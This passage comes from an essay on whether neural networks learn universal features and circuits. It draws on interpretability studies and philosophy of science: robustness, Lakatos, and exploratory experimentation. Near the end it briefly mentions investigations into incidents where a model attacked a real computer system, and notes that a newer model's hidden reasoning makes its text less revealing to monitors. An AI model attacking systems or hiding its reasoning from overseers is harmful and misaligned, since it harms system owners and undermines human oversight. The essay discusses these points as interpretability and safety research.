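The weights thus form a wave with a whole number of cycles. Symmetry determines the family of features here, but not which member a particular unit learns. That resembles weak universality and agrees with findings in modular addition, where networks learn waves of different frequencies. However, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those networks, because it requires complex weights, and Marchetti and colleagues don't know whether attention satisfies its assumptions. The theorem also doesn't cover waves confined to a small area,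 such as the Gabor filters that recur in almost every image model.

Even exactly equal outputs are little evidence that two networks have similar earlier layers. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce the same image of a skull, one evolved and one trained. They gave the trained network the same layered architecture as the evolved one and trained it on the evolved network's colour at each pixel. Changing certain single weights in the evolved network makes the skull wink or changes the size of its mouth, but in the trained network such changes distort the whole picture. The contrast remained when they looked at the activations along other axes and changed the weights in random directions, so a rotation of the activation space probably doesn't explain it.

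In this case, the networks' internals depended on how each network arrived at its solution, as well as on architecture and function. But these are tiny networks that each draw one picture, and a defender of contravariance could reply that the task was too easy, or the network too large, to force a single solution.

### Ten models are not ten observations

Matches across many models would be more convincing if the models were independent. Most public language models learn from overlapping web data, nearly all are transformers, and many reuse an existing tokenizer. Some also learn from another model's outputs, such as the version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained on text from its R1 model.

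A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. If every pair among n models has results that correlate at r, their average is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. With r = 0.5, ten models are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of additional models can raise this above 2. The right value of r for a given feature is usually unknown.

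Shared mistakes are a better sign of a common source than shared successes, because the structure of the world can't explain the mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. The models also tended to do badly on the same kinds of question, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.98.

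Fukui attributes the agreement to shared training text, but the answer key may explain some of it. About 44% of the shared errors were about whether a script was used for religion, which is often debatable. The correlations averaged 0.87 without that kind of question, though only nine kinds were left. The test also covered only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether they have the same internal features.

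Biologists have a similar problem when they compare species, because shared traits can come from descent or convergence. Bats and whales both have finger bones because they inherited them from a common ancestor, whereas swimming fins evolved separately in several lineages. Only convergence suggests that a problem has few good solutions. Cao and Yamins describe a case in which several solutions were possible, but evolution happened to produce only one and the descendants kept it. Biologists who looked only at the living species might mistake this accident for a necessity. Features that recur across today's transformers could also be accidents that later models inherited.

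In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein explained how shared descent can distort statistics, and proposed a correction. Suppose that 40 species fall into two groups of 20 close relatives, and that the species in one group are both larger and longer-lived. A plot of all 40 shows a strong correlation between size and lifespan, but each trait may have changed only once, when the two groups separated. Felsenstein's method uses differences between relatives instead of the raw values. For two species with trait values x₁ and x₂, it computes

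contrast = (x₁ − x₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the branches since their common ancestor. The same step at each fork in the family tree turns 40 related species into 39 independent contrasts. The method assumes that the tree is known and that traits change by a random walk.

Neural networks don't have a family tree of this kind, because a model can take its architecture from one predecessor, its tokenizer from another and its training text from several sources. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes an "evolutionary tree" that places models with similar representations close together. The tree is useful for seeing which models are alike, but using it to correct for ancestry would be circular, because shared ancestry is one possible reason they are alike. A proper correction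 would need records of each model's data, code and starting weights.

### Experiments that change the suspected cause

AI researchers have a great advantage over biologists because they can rerun the history they study with something changed. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small Goldfish models that had no training text in common. Each model learned a single language, and the non-English training texts in the main analysis contained at most 0.1% English. The models had the same architecture but separate vocabularies. The team ran translations of the same sentences through pairs of models and compared their last-layer representations using CKA. On one standard set of sentences, CKA averaged 0.78 across 36 pairs, compared with 0.17 when the team shuffled the translations.

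Models can therefore develop similar layers without reading the same documents. To see whether they need the same design, Zhou and colleagues also compared five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups. Their average similarity was 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences. But all five are transformers, so their architectures differ only modestly.

Models trained on related languages were more similar. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and the difference in syntax between two languages was the best single predictor of CKA. If the models were alike only because their texts describe the same world, syntax shouldn't matter. However, speakers of related languages often share more news, history and translated books, so the content of the texts may explain part of the effect.

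Like Cheng and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues then transferred rotated activations for a country, but from the English model to another language's model. This made that country's capital a more probable answer in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. The rate was 76% to 98% with the receiving model's own activations and about 50% with random activations. The test is lenient because any increase in probability counts as a success, even if the model would still name the original capital. The researchers also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language.

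Edamadaka and colleagues compared 59 models, mostly of molecules, materials or proteins, and varied how far the inputs were from the training data. On materials like those in training, models that predicted energies well resembled the best model, while weak models differed from one another. Models trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture.

On large molecules unlike the training data of most of the materials models, the models agreed less about which inputs were close neighbours, but global measures showed nearly all of their representations becoming more alike. The representations contained much the same limited information and now grouped by architecture. A high similarity score can therefore mean that models all fail to capture the same information.

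Edamadaka and colleagues interpret the trend among the better materials models as convergence on physical reality, but shared data could also produce it. The best model's training data included the dataset used for this test. Other models trained on that dataset would probably both do well on the test and resemble the best model. Better evidence for a common structure comes from small molecules, where models given a molecule as a string of text partly agreed with models given the positions of its atoms. This agreement can't come simply from both models receiving the same kind of input, although the two formats contain nearly the same information for these molecules.

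Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, examined how performance declines as the input gets noisier. They used nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. If a fraction ε of the words or characters is corrupted, the share of performance that remains is roughly

retained performance = exp(−kε)

For deleted words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 in all nine models. For replaced characters, it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70.

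To find out why the models responded alike to missing words, Tao and colleagues briefly trained eight other language models, with different architectures and pretraining methods, to give related sentences similar representations. The models' values of k ranged from 2.1 to 9.7 before this training and from 1.41 to 1.57 after it. Tao and colleagues conclude that the training objective causes the agreement. But this training also used the same 50,000 sentence pairs for all eight models, so the experiment alone doesn't separate the objective from the data. The nine original models support the conclusion because their values of k were the same even though they were trained differently.

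Tokenizers explain much of the disagreement about characters. Deleting a word removes its tokens, but changing one letter can make a tokenizer split the word into different pieces, and each tokenizer splits it differently. Models that shared a tokenizer differed much less in their response to character changes. A ninth newly trained model, which reads single characters, kept 70% of its performance when a tenth of the characters were wrong, compared with 49% to 55% for three models that read pieces of words. All these measurements concern outputs, which can be similar even when the models differ internally. Among the ordinary language models that Tao and colleagues tested, responses to missing words were nearly the same even though the geometry of the middle layers varied widely.

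### A design that could separate the causes

These experiments each change one or two factors. Wang and colleagues kept the text the same and replaced a transformer with Mamba, while Zhou and colleagues kept the architecture and replaced the text. We can't combine their results because one measures similarity as a correlation between SAE entries and the other as a CKA score.

A better design would combine the changes in one experiment. Researchers could use two architectures, two training objectives, and two collections of text that cover the same subjects but share no documents. With three seeds per combination, they would train 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 networks. Pairs that differ only in seed would show the highest similarity to expect, and pairs that differ in just one other factor would show how much that factor matters. Pairs that differ in text, architecture and objective would be the most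 informative about the world's influence on what networks learn, because the subject matter is the main thing they still share.

A third collection could describe an altered world. For instance, it could be artificial text in which each country's capital changes at random from one document to the next. If networks trained on it still arranged countries and capitals as other networks do, the facts about capitals could not explain the similarity.

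To tell whether networks converge because few solutions exist or because training favours simple ones, researchers would need to train a new network with a penalty for resembling an existing one. If the new network performs just as well with different internals, other solutions exist and ordinary training tends to miss them. If it performs worse, that is some evidence that solutions are scarce, although a better search might still find an alternative. Researchers could also vary the difficulty of the task while keeping the inputs fixed, for example by training networks to sort the same photographs into ten categories or a thousand.

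The 24 networks form 276 pairs, but each network appears in 23 of them, so the analysis should treat the training runs, not the pairs, as the observations. It should also check how much information the representations contain, since Edamadaka and colleagues found that models can agree because they all lack information. Training and analysing 24 networks would be practical at the size of the Goldfish models, which have at most 125 million parameters. Repeating the experiment with the largest models would take far more compute, so for those a documented history of data, code and starting weights may be the best available substitute.

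## What makes cross-model comparison an exploratory method?

Most comparisons between networks are exploratory because they begin without a specific hypothesis to test. Gurnee and colleagues had no theory of which units the copies of GPT-2 medium would share. They computed about 39 billion correlations and examined the results. By contrast, an experiment with 24 networks, designed to separate the possible causes of recurrence, would begin with a list of those causes.

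### Experimenting without a theory to test

Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, calls this way of working exploratory experimentation. He considers it typical of periods in which scientists have no theory of their subject, and perhaps not even the concepts to describe it. Many of his cases come from early research on electricity and magnetism. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, finds four main characteristics in Steinle's account:

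1. The experimenter varies the conditions systematically.
2. The aim is to find regularities, often of the form "if this, then that".
3. Stating the regularities often requires new concepts, or changes to old ones.
4. The experimenter looks for the simplest arrangement that still produces the effect.

Richard Burian described a very similar practice in biology in the same year. In *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, he returns to his main example, the Belgian biologist Jean Brachet, who in 1927 began to study where nucleic acids occur in embryos. The orthodox view then was that RNA occurred in plants and DNA in animals. By 1940 Brachet could stain the two separately, using an enzyme that attacks only RNA. He saw that RNA decreased in young embryos as DNA increased, and guessed that cells make DNA out of RNA, but his later results suggested instead that DNA influences the formation of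 RNA. He kept adding techniques, such as radioactive tracers, and by 1952 he had strong evidence that cells need plenty of RNA to make protein. He had not set out to study protein synthesis, and no theory had led him to it.

Such experiments still depend on theory. Brachet, for example, had to know what his enzyme did. The philosopher Kenneth Waters (2007) therefore distinguishes between experiments that theory informs and those it directs. In a directed experiment, "a theory generates expectations about what will be observed" (Waters, quoted in Termine, Ratti and Facchini, *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, 2024).

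Comparisons between networks mostly fit this description of theory-informed exploration. Researchers change the seed, size, architecture or data, record what stays the same, and name it, as with "high-low frequency detectors". The universality hypothesis informs this work by suggesting that networks share parts, but it doesn't predict what those parts are. For example, researchers couldn't have derived from it that GPT-2 has units for single letters of the alphabet.

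One could object that researchers looking for shared parts aren't exploring, because they already know what they want to find. Elliott considers the same objection to calling toxicology exploratory, since toxicologists know they are looking for harm. He replies that the experimenters in Steinle's cases sometimes also knew which effect they were after, but didn't know the regularities that governed when and how it occurred.

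The ease of measurement also encourages exploration. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, argues that instruments that measure many things at once can make exploring more efficient for biologists than testing one hypothesis at a time. Neural networks are an extreme case, because researchers can record every unit on any input.

### From correlations to an intervention

While inspecting universal units by hand, Gurnee and colleagues found one that seemed to respond only to whether the previous token contained a comma. Their automated tests covered only properties of the current token, so they shifted the labels by one position and ran the tests again. This revealed many more units that respond to the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6.

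Gurnee and colleagues then used the units' output weights to calculate how each unit affects the probability of every possible next token. Some units raise or lower the probability of one group of tokens. Others divide the whole vocabulary in two, for instance by making tokens that begin with a space more likely and the rest less likely. The units that lower a group's probability were active far more often when the next token belonged to that group. They suggest that these units respond when such a token is plausible but not certain.

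Up to this point, Gurnee and colleagues had only observed the network. They then intervened on it, and one of their interventions concerned attention heads, which often direct all their attention to a marker at the beginning of the text. In GPT-2 medium, what a typical head copies from the marker is about 19 times smaller than what it copies from other tokens, so attending to the marker practically switches the head off. They suspected that some units control whether a head switches off in this way. They used the weights to find the unit in layer 4 that should push one particular head most strongly towards the marker, then deleted that unit's contribution to the head's input. As they had expected, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

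However, they had chosen this unit for its weights, not because it had matches in other copies. They found the unit that makes GPT-2 medium less confident in the same way, while examining the units with the largest weights, where it ranked 15th. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the model's uncertainty rose much more than it did for 20 randomly chosen units, though in some cases more activation made the model more certain.

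The correlations and the interventions therefore mostly concern different units. A complete cycle would remove a family found through correlation, such as the previous-token units, from all five copies and check whether the same kinds of prediction got worse in each.

### Looking for what is universal

Gurnee and colleagues' rule for discovering important features and circuits is to "look for that which is universal". According to Elliott, Waters found something similar in classical genetics, where geneticists mostly used the principles of inheritance to investigate other biological processes rather than testing the principles themselves.

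The rule assumes that shared parts are both easier to interpret and more fundamental. A part could easily have one property without the other. For example, a unit that responds to a single letter is easy to interpret, but the model might perform well without it.

There is some evidence that universal units are easier to interpret. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a unit that detects one specific thing, while the activity of other units usually follows roughly a bell curve. But the method of comparison may favour units with rare, strong responses. If a unit responds to one word and almost nothing else, that word accounts for nearly all of its correlation with other units, so a unit in a second network only has to respond similarly to that word to count as a match. In a fairer test, people would interpret a mixture of universal and other units without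 knowing which were which.

The main evidence that shared parts are more fundamental comes from experiments that remove them. Removing universal units substantially changed GPT-2's predictions, and removing stable SAE entries did more harm than removing unstable ones. Neither experiment shows that unmatched parts are unimportant as a group.

The rule can also miss regularities that recur. In GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, almost all the units that are active most of the time have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues can't explain this pattern. Most of these units have no close match in other copies, so someone who examined only universal units would overlook them.

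Sometimes the parts that matter don't recur across models. An auditor checking whether a model has been trained to favour a government's positions needs to find what that model has and others lack. Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders with entries reserved for individual models to find such differences.

### The argument from robustness

A more general reason to trust results that recur is that a result that survives many independent changes is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. Levins (1966) applied this argument from robustness to mathematical models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Every model simplifies, so a result may come from the simplification instead of the biology. Levins therefore recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share the biological assumption of interest. If they agree, that is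 evidence that the result comes from the shared assumption and not from any one model's simplifications.

He also gave an example of a result that is not robust. In a standard model, a population of size x grows at the rate

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where r is how fast the population can grow and K is how many animals the environment can support. If K fluctuates, a high r makes the average population smaller, because it also speeds up the crash whenever there are more than K animals. But suppose that predators take a fixed share p of the population, which adds the term −px. With a constant K, the population then settles at

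x = K(1 − p/r)

which is larger when r is high. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, a population with r = 0.2 settles at 500 and one with r = 0.5 at 800. A single realistic addition can reverse the conclusion.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the argument to instruments, experiments and the senses. He recommends using several independent methods, looking for what they agree on, finding out how far the agreement extends, and explaining where it breaks down. If each of m independent methods has a probability p of misleading us, the probability that all of them do is

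p × p × … × p = pᵐ

If three methods each mislead us 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will mislead us at once only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each method's errors come from a flaw that all three share, they will all mislead us at least 10% of the time, and adding more methods with the same flaw won't bring that below 10%.

Wimsatt's main example of false robustness is a set of twelve models of group selection, in which natural selection favours some groups of organisms over others. Almost all of the models implied that group selection rarely matters. Then the biologist Michael Wade experimented with flour beetles and found that group selection could outweigh selection among individuals. He went back to the models and identified five unrealistic assumptions, each of which counted strongly against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and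 five models made all five. Some of the biologists who built the models were sympathetic to group selection, so a shared prejudice against it can't explain the bias.

Comparisons of networks only partly meet the condition of independence, because the networks often share data and design, and the comparison methods can share weaknesses too.

| Method | What it uses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
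| Unit correlations, CKA, nearest neighbours | Activations on a set of inputs | Different properties may always occur together in those inputs |
| Matching SAE entries | The same activations, rewritten by an SAE | The same problem, and the SAE may divide up the activations arbitrarily |
| Reading a circuit from the weights | Weights, and an interpretation of the features they connect | The interpretation may be wrong |
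| Removing a part | Changes in the output | Different mechanisms may have the same effect, or a spare copy may hide the damage |

CKA and nearest-neighbour scores are partly independent, since wide layers inflate only CKA. But if fur and dogs always appear together in the inputs, neither score can distinguish a fur feature from a dog feature, and unit correlations can't either. Agreement among all three is then little better as evidence than a single result. Induction heads in small models have much better support, because Olsson and colleagues tested them on random tokens, worked out the mechanism from the weights, removed the heads and altered the architecture.

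Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can depend on different materials, assumptions or theories and still fail to support a robustness argument. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach doubts that statistical independence captures the kind of diversity such arguments need. He prefers an approach based on Paul Horwich's idea that varied evidence is valuable because it eliminates rival explanations.

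By that standard, a sixth copy of GPT-2 trained from another seed would be of little use, since it would eliminate few explanations that the first five had left open. Finding the same feature in a Mamba model, which has no attention heads, can rule out the explanation that the feature depends on them. Training a second SAE on the same model can show that a missing match comes from the SAE rather than the model, as Paulo and Belrose found. This is Wimsatt's last step, explaining where agreement breaks down.

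### Where testing begins

Exploration becomes testing when researchers have an explanation and know what result would count against it. The count of universal units in GPT-2 was exploratory. Researchers found that 1.3% of units were universal, but 50% would have been just as much of a finding, because no result would have refuted a particular explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues also used a comparison between models to test an explanation. Near the end of GPT-2, units that raise the probability of particular tokens give way to units that lower it. This pattern might have arisen because GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to represent incoming tokens and to score possible next ones. If so, models with two separate tables should lack the pattern. The Pythia models have separate tables but show largely the same pattern, so the researchers could reject this explanation.

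The opposite result would have been harder to interpret, because the shared table is only one of the differences between Pythia and GPT-2 that could have caused it. The test also wasn't directed by theory in Waters's sense, since no theory had predicted the pattern. Jeong and colleagues' experiment is much closer to being theory-directed, because they worked out before training which representations of S5 a network could favour.

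If researchers define a family of units by studying one network, the family will fit that network, so a test needs networks that played no part in the definition. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers also state what they are explaining, under which assumptions and with what uncertainty. Gurnee and colleagues' figure of 1.3%, for instance, describes only one copy of GPT-2 medium. Repeating the count with each of the other copies as the reference would give five figures, and their spread would show how much the share depends on the copy.

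## Is universality a finding or a working assumption?

Since 2020, the universality hypothesis has influenced where researchers look when they explore without a theory. Olah and colleagues intended this, presenting their three claims both as empirical claims about neural networks and as "normative claims about how it's useful to understand them".

A universality claim can be false and still be useful as a working assumption. Only about 1.3% of the units in GPT-2 medium closely match units in the other copies, so "most units recur" is false there, but looking for the recurring units first could still be a good way to start. A claim can also be true without saving any effort. Two networks might share every feature, yet finding those features in the second could take as much work as if no one had studied the first.

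The double role also makes the claim easy to defend, because someone can answer a failed measurement by saying the idea is still a useful guide. Olah and colleagues didn't do this. They suspected the hypothesis was true, but left it to further work to establish whether a few recurring low-level vision features were "the exception or the rule". They also thought research on circuits would continue even if those features turned out to be the exception.

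### How later texts treat the claim

Chughtai and colleagues thought the question mattered more, because so much research examined only a single small model. If universality is false, they warned, the field "may be wasting substantial effort" and should instead study the models people care about.

The two positions are compatible. If universality is false, researchers can still trace circuits, but they would no longer be justified in studying small models just because they are convenient.

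*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 review, goes much further and calls universality a "fundamental premise". It argues that without universality each network could have its own procedure for the same task, which would make identifying circuits "combinatorially unsolvable". This doesn't follow, because differences between networks don't make any one of them harder to analyze. Olah and colleagues worked out the curve detectors in InceptionV1 without needing to know whether other networks had them. Without universality, researchers would have to do more separate analyses. The argument also leaves out the possibility that networks share some procedures but not others. The review maps the literature without assessing the quality of individual studies, so it is better evidence of how people in the field talk than of whether the hypothesis is true.

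In their 2024 review, Bereska and Gavves treat universality as both an assumption and a hypothesis. They discuss it in a chapter called "Core Concepts and Assumptions", but they state it as a weak and a strong hypothesis and report evidence only for the weak one. They also define "motif" in a way that assumes universality, as a repeated pattern of features or circuits that emerges across models and tasks, so calling a pattern in one network a motif implies that other networks have it too.

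Barez and colleagues take the most cautious position in their November 2026 survey. They write that each of the field's core hypotheses holds in some settings and fails in others, and that methods built on these hypotheses inherit those limits. But they state universality so cautiously that it is hard to think of a result that would contradict it. In their formal statement, models "tend to" develop similar representations or algorithms, these "often" approximate a form that the task determines, and the degree of convergence depends on size, architecture and data.

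### What a refutable version would say

Universality can count as an empirical regularity only if the claim specifies a range of models, a rate, a null baseline and what would count against it. For induction heads, the claim might be that at least 90% of transformers with two or more layers, trained on ordinary text for longer than a specified time, contain a head that passes the random-token test more clearly than any head in an untrained network of the same shape. Each trained model without such a head would count against the claim, and enough of them would refute it.

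The rate determines how many networks researchers have to examine. If a feature occurs in a share q of networks, the chance that m independently chosen networks all have it is

qᵐ

Olah and colleagues illustrated curve detectors with four architectures. If a feature appeared in 47% of networks, the chance of finding it in all four of four independent networks would be about 5%. Finding it in all four therefore rules out only rates below about 47%, at the usual 5% level. To rule out rates below 90%, researchers would need to find the feature in 29 networks out of 29, and in more if the networks share data or design.

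A baseline of untrained networks matters because interpretability methods can find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. The paper warns that several interpretability methods, including SAEs and even causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If a method finds shared features in two untrained networks, finding them in two trained networks is only weak evidence for universality.

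A regularity should also give some reason to expect that the next model will fit it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, contrast a law, "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure", with a statement that could be true by coincidence, "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald". "Every vision model examined so far has curve detectors" might be either. Work on induction heads has come closer to a law, because Aoyama and colleagues found conditions under which the heads form and others under which they never do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that research on circuits usually lacks such principles, and they describe the results on universality as mixed.

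Universality would instead be an assumption if researchers relied on it and kept working the same way when it failed. There is some evidence that they do, since the July 2026 review repeated the premise three years after Chughtai and colleagues published evidence against strong universality. But Chughtai and colleagues also recommended "robustness checks" in many models, and several groups have since compared circuits across model families and reported failures of universality.

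In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it, too, was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical work. The post's eight authors include Chughtai, Nanda and Smith. Chughtai and Nanda had recommended a similar move in case universality failed. But the post presents the move as a way to solve safety problems directly and measure progress with empirical feedback, so it is weak evidence that the failures of universality changed anyone's mind.

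### New predictions or a rescue?

When networks trained on the same group task learned different representations, researchers replaced strong universality with weak universality. When some networks then seemed to use a different algorithm, McCracken and colleagues proposed a more abstract algorithm that covered all the networks. In making these revisions, researchers may have been learning where the hypothesis applies, or they may have been protecting it from the evidence.

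The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists protect their central ideas by changing other assumptions, and he judged those changes by whether they predict new facts that turn out to be true. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the calculated position. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but they never found the planet they proposed, Vulcan. If they had replied that Vulcan was invisible, they would have saved the theory without predicting anything. Lakatos called a series of changes progressive if it led to successful predictions, and degenerating if it only protected the central idea.

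Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Lakatos when they distinguish an explanation's fit to existing data from its success with new data. They also give a formula, based on an idea of the physicist David Deutsch, that penalizes explanations for convenient additions:

score(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E assigns to the data, and k(E) is the complexity of E, which we can measure as its length in bits. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit raises its score.

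Suppose that 50 networks each learn one of four sets of features. If an explanation gives each set an equal chance, the data have a probability of (1/4)⁵⁰, so encoding them takes 100 bits. Listing which set each network learned would raise the probability to 1, but the list itself would take 100 bits, so nothing would be gained. Now suppose that 44 of the networks learned the same set and two learned each of the others. With an explanation that implied these proportions, encoding the data would take only about 36 bits. This explanation would be better than "equal chance" if it took less than about 64 extra bits to state. Weak universality could score better in this way if it specified which features are likely, and not only which are possible.

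The retreat arguably rescued the hypothesis from contrary evidence. Chughtai and colleagues had expected that, if strong universality were true, networks would learn simple representations before complex ones. They first measured simplicity by dimension, and for S5 they expected nothing above four dimensions. But the networks often learned five-dimensional representations. They also learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign, even though standard-sign has the same dimension and performs better for the same total weight size. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that a better measure of complexity might exist, but this is hard to test until someone specifies the measure.

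"A Toy Model of Universality" reported that strong universality failed and introduced a weak version, which holds that there are underlying principles that each network implements in a "somewhat arbitrary way". This weak version rules out almost nothing unless someone lists the possible features, as the paper did for groups.

Changes in terminology make the problem worse. Barez and colleagues use the newer sense of weak universality, which requires only shared algorithms, yet they count recurring features as evidence for it. Recurring features then support the claim even though differing features don't count against it.

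A claim of universality can also become trivial if it describes what the networks share too abstractly. For example, any two networks that add correctly modulo 113 share the "algorithm" of returning the right remainder.

The best reply is that, for groups, later versions of the hypothesis ruled out more than earlier ones. McCracken and colleagues derived a logarithmic rule for the number of frequencies and largely confirmed it in experiments. Neither strong nor weak universality implies this rule. Jeong and colleagues worked out in advance which representations of S5 could become dominant. Wu and colleagues explained why networks prefer the standard representation to standard-sign, but this earns less credit by Lakatos's standard because the preference was already known.

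The logarithmic rule also failed for networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable input vectors, so the account is testable. Restricting it to networks with trainable input vectors would be ad hoc if the only reason were to exclude this exception, but it would be progress if the reason also predicted something new, such as how many frequencies a network uses when only some of its input vectors are trainable.

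By this test, the research on groups has been progressive, but it is less clear that its success is due to the general hypothesis. The predictions came from the mathematics of groups, which provides a list of possible features, and nobody has a comparable list for language or photographs. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form is precise, but they obtained it by fitting data, not from the idea that networks converge.

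Lakatos would probably not have accepted this objection as it stands. In his account, the central idea of a research programme, its "hard core", makes no predictions on its own. Researchers agree not to test it directly, and they judge it by the success of the more specific hypotheses around it. Universality could then be a legitimate working assumption, as long as it keeps leading to findings. This describes the work on groups quite well. Lakatos's account also implies that researchers should be willing to give up the assumption for language models if the specific hypotheses there stop predicting anything new.

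### Is it too early to judge?

Lakatos mostly judged research programmes in hindsight, after decades of work, and thought new ones deserved lenient treatment. His critic Paul Feyerabend objected that this leaves the test without force. A programme that looks degenerate may recover, and since Lakatos set no time limit, his standard can never show that researchers should abandon it. A verdict on the universality hypothesis would be especially insecure, since its best-known wording dates from 2020.

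The test also requires some agreement about what the central idea is. Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a field without a paradigm, because researchers didn't agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. Bereska and Gavves still called the field "pre-paradigmatic" in 2024, citing the difficulty of pinning down what a feature is. A year later, Ayonrinde and Jaburi thought researchers had begun to agree on shared problems and methods.

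Their disagreement affects the verdict on universality. Individual units in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity, but Wang and colleagues found much more when they compared SAE entries. This was a better measurement if features were always supposed to be directions, but a change that saved the claim if the hypothesis had been about units. Olah and colleagues defined features as directions from the start, which favours the first reading, but they often used single units as examples.

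Still, a hypothesis should be refutable even in a young field. Olah and colleagues themselves held claims about circuits to a strict standard: someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. Training many small networks also takes little compute, and Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 for a single comparison. The number of fair tests a hypothesis could have failed is probably a better measure of its maturity than its age.

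### What depends on the claim

Some research would lose most of its value without universality, while other work hardly needs it.

| Practice | What has to carry over between models | What remains if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Studying toy models to explain large ones | The mechanism, or at least the list of possible mechanisms | Experience with the methods |
| Looking for a known circuit in a new model | The circuit, within some range of models | A first guess about where to look |
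| Cataloguing features | The features, at known rates | A description of one model |
| Refitting a tool to each new model | The reliability of the procedure | A tool for the original model |
| Explaining one model's behaviour | Nothing | The full explanation |

Generalizing from one network is riskiest with toy models. Chughtai and colleagues found only two of the six possible circuits in their main S5 network, and had to study many more networks to see others in use. By the earlier formula, if one network in ten has a certain circuit, researchers need to examine 29 networks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Examining that many networks is easy for S5 but very expensive for large language models.

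Barez and colleagues say that detailed findings about large models should transfer more readily if the models' representations converge. If the models converge only on algorithms, even a complete understanding of one model might not apply to another.

A catalogue of one model's features may also explain little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare making one to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. The comparison is a little unfair, because a catalogue can supply the observations that a later theory has to explain. But a catalogue would be much more useful if it recorded how often each feature occurs and under which training conditions.

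Anthropic's interpretability team has recently moved towards work that depends less on universality. For years it mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model's text may reveal less of what it is doing. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models have behaved badly.

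Investigators who want to know why one model attacked a real computer system don't need any other model to have the same features. They need methods that work on that model, but they can test the methods on it.

Monitoring tools need a little more universality, because developers want to use them on each new model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such tool, the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It uses Jacobians, tables that show how strongly small changes in a layer's activations affect later values in the model. An earlier version averaged these tables over many positions in text. The new one groups similar activations, fits a table to each group, and combines the tables into one linear map per layer, using learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts.

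Researchers can repeat this procedure on a new model even if its features are unlike the old model's. But they can't assume that the new map will be as reliable as the old one. That assumption is also a claim about what recurs across models, though a much weaker one than universality, and researchers can check it separately for each model.

Other parts of Anthropic's programme still depend on regularities across training runs. Lindsey says the team wants to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models. No one can examine a model that doesn't exist yet, so anyone making such a forecast has to assume that similar training will affect its internals as it affected those of earlier models. The effects have to be similar at the level of description the forecast uses, but the same units or circuits don't have to form.

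## Does expecting universality affect which results are reported?

If researchers expect networks to share features and circuits and look mainly for shared ones, the published record could make universality seem better supported than it is. This could happen without dishonesty, because expectations can influence each of the many small decisions in a study.

Philosophers call observation theory-laden when what people observe depends partly on what they already believe. Termine and colleagues trace the idea to Norwood Russell Hanson and Thomas Kuhn, and note that later philosophers extended it to experiments. They also describe Wolfgang Pietsch's distinction between two ways machine learning can depend on theory. A method is externally theory-laden if people need theory to frame the problem and choose the relevant variables. It can still be internally theory-independent if it processes the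 data without assumptions about how those variables are related. The correlations that Gurnee and colleagues computed fit both descriptions. Computing them requires no assumptions about what any unit in GPT-2 responds to, but people decided to compare single units, chose the text and set the threshold.

This dependence on theory is often useful. It distorts the published record only if it makes researchers more likely to report one answer regardless of whether it is true. There is a fair amount of evidence that researchers' choices have changed conclusions about universality, but hardly any about why they made those choices.

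### Choosing features and measures

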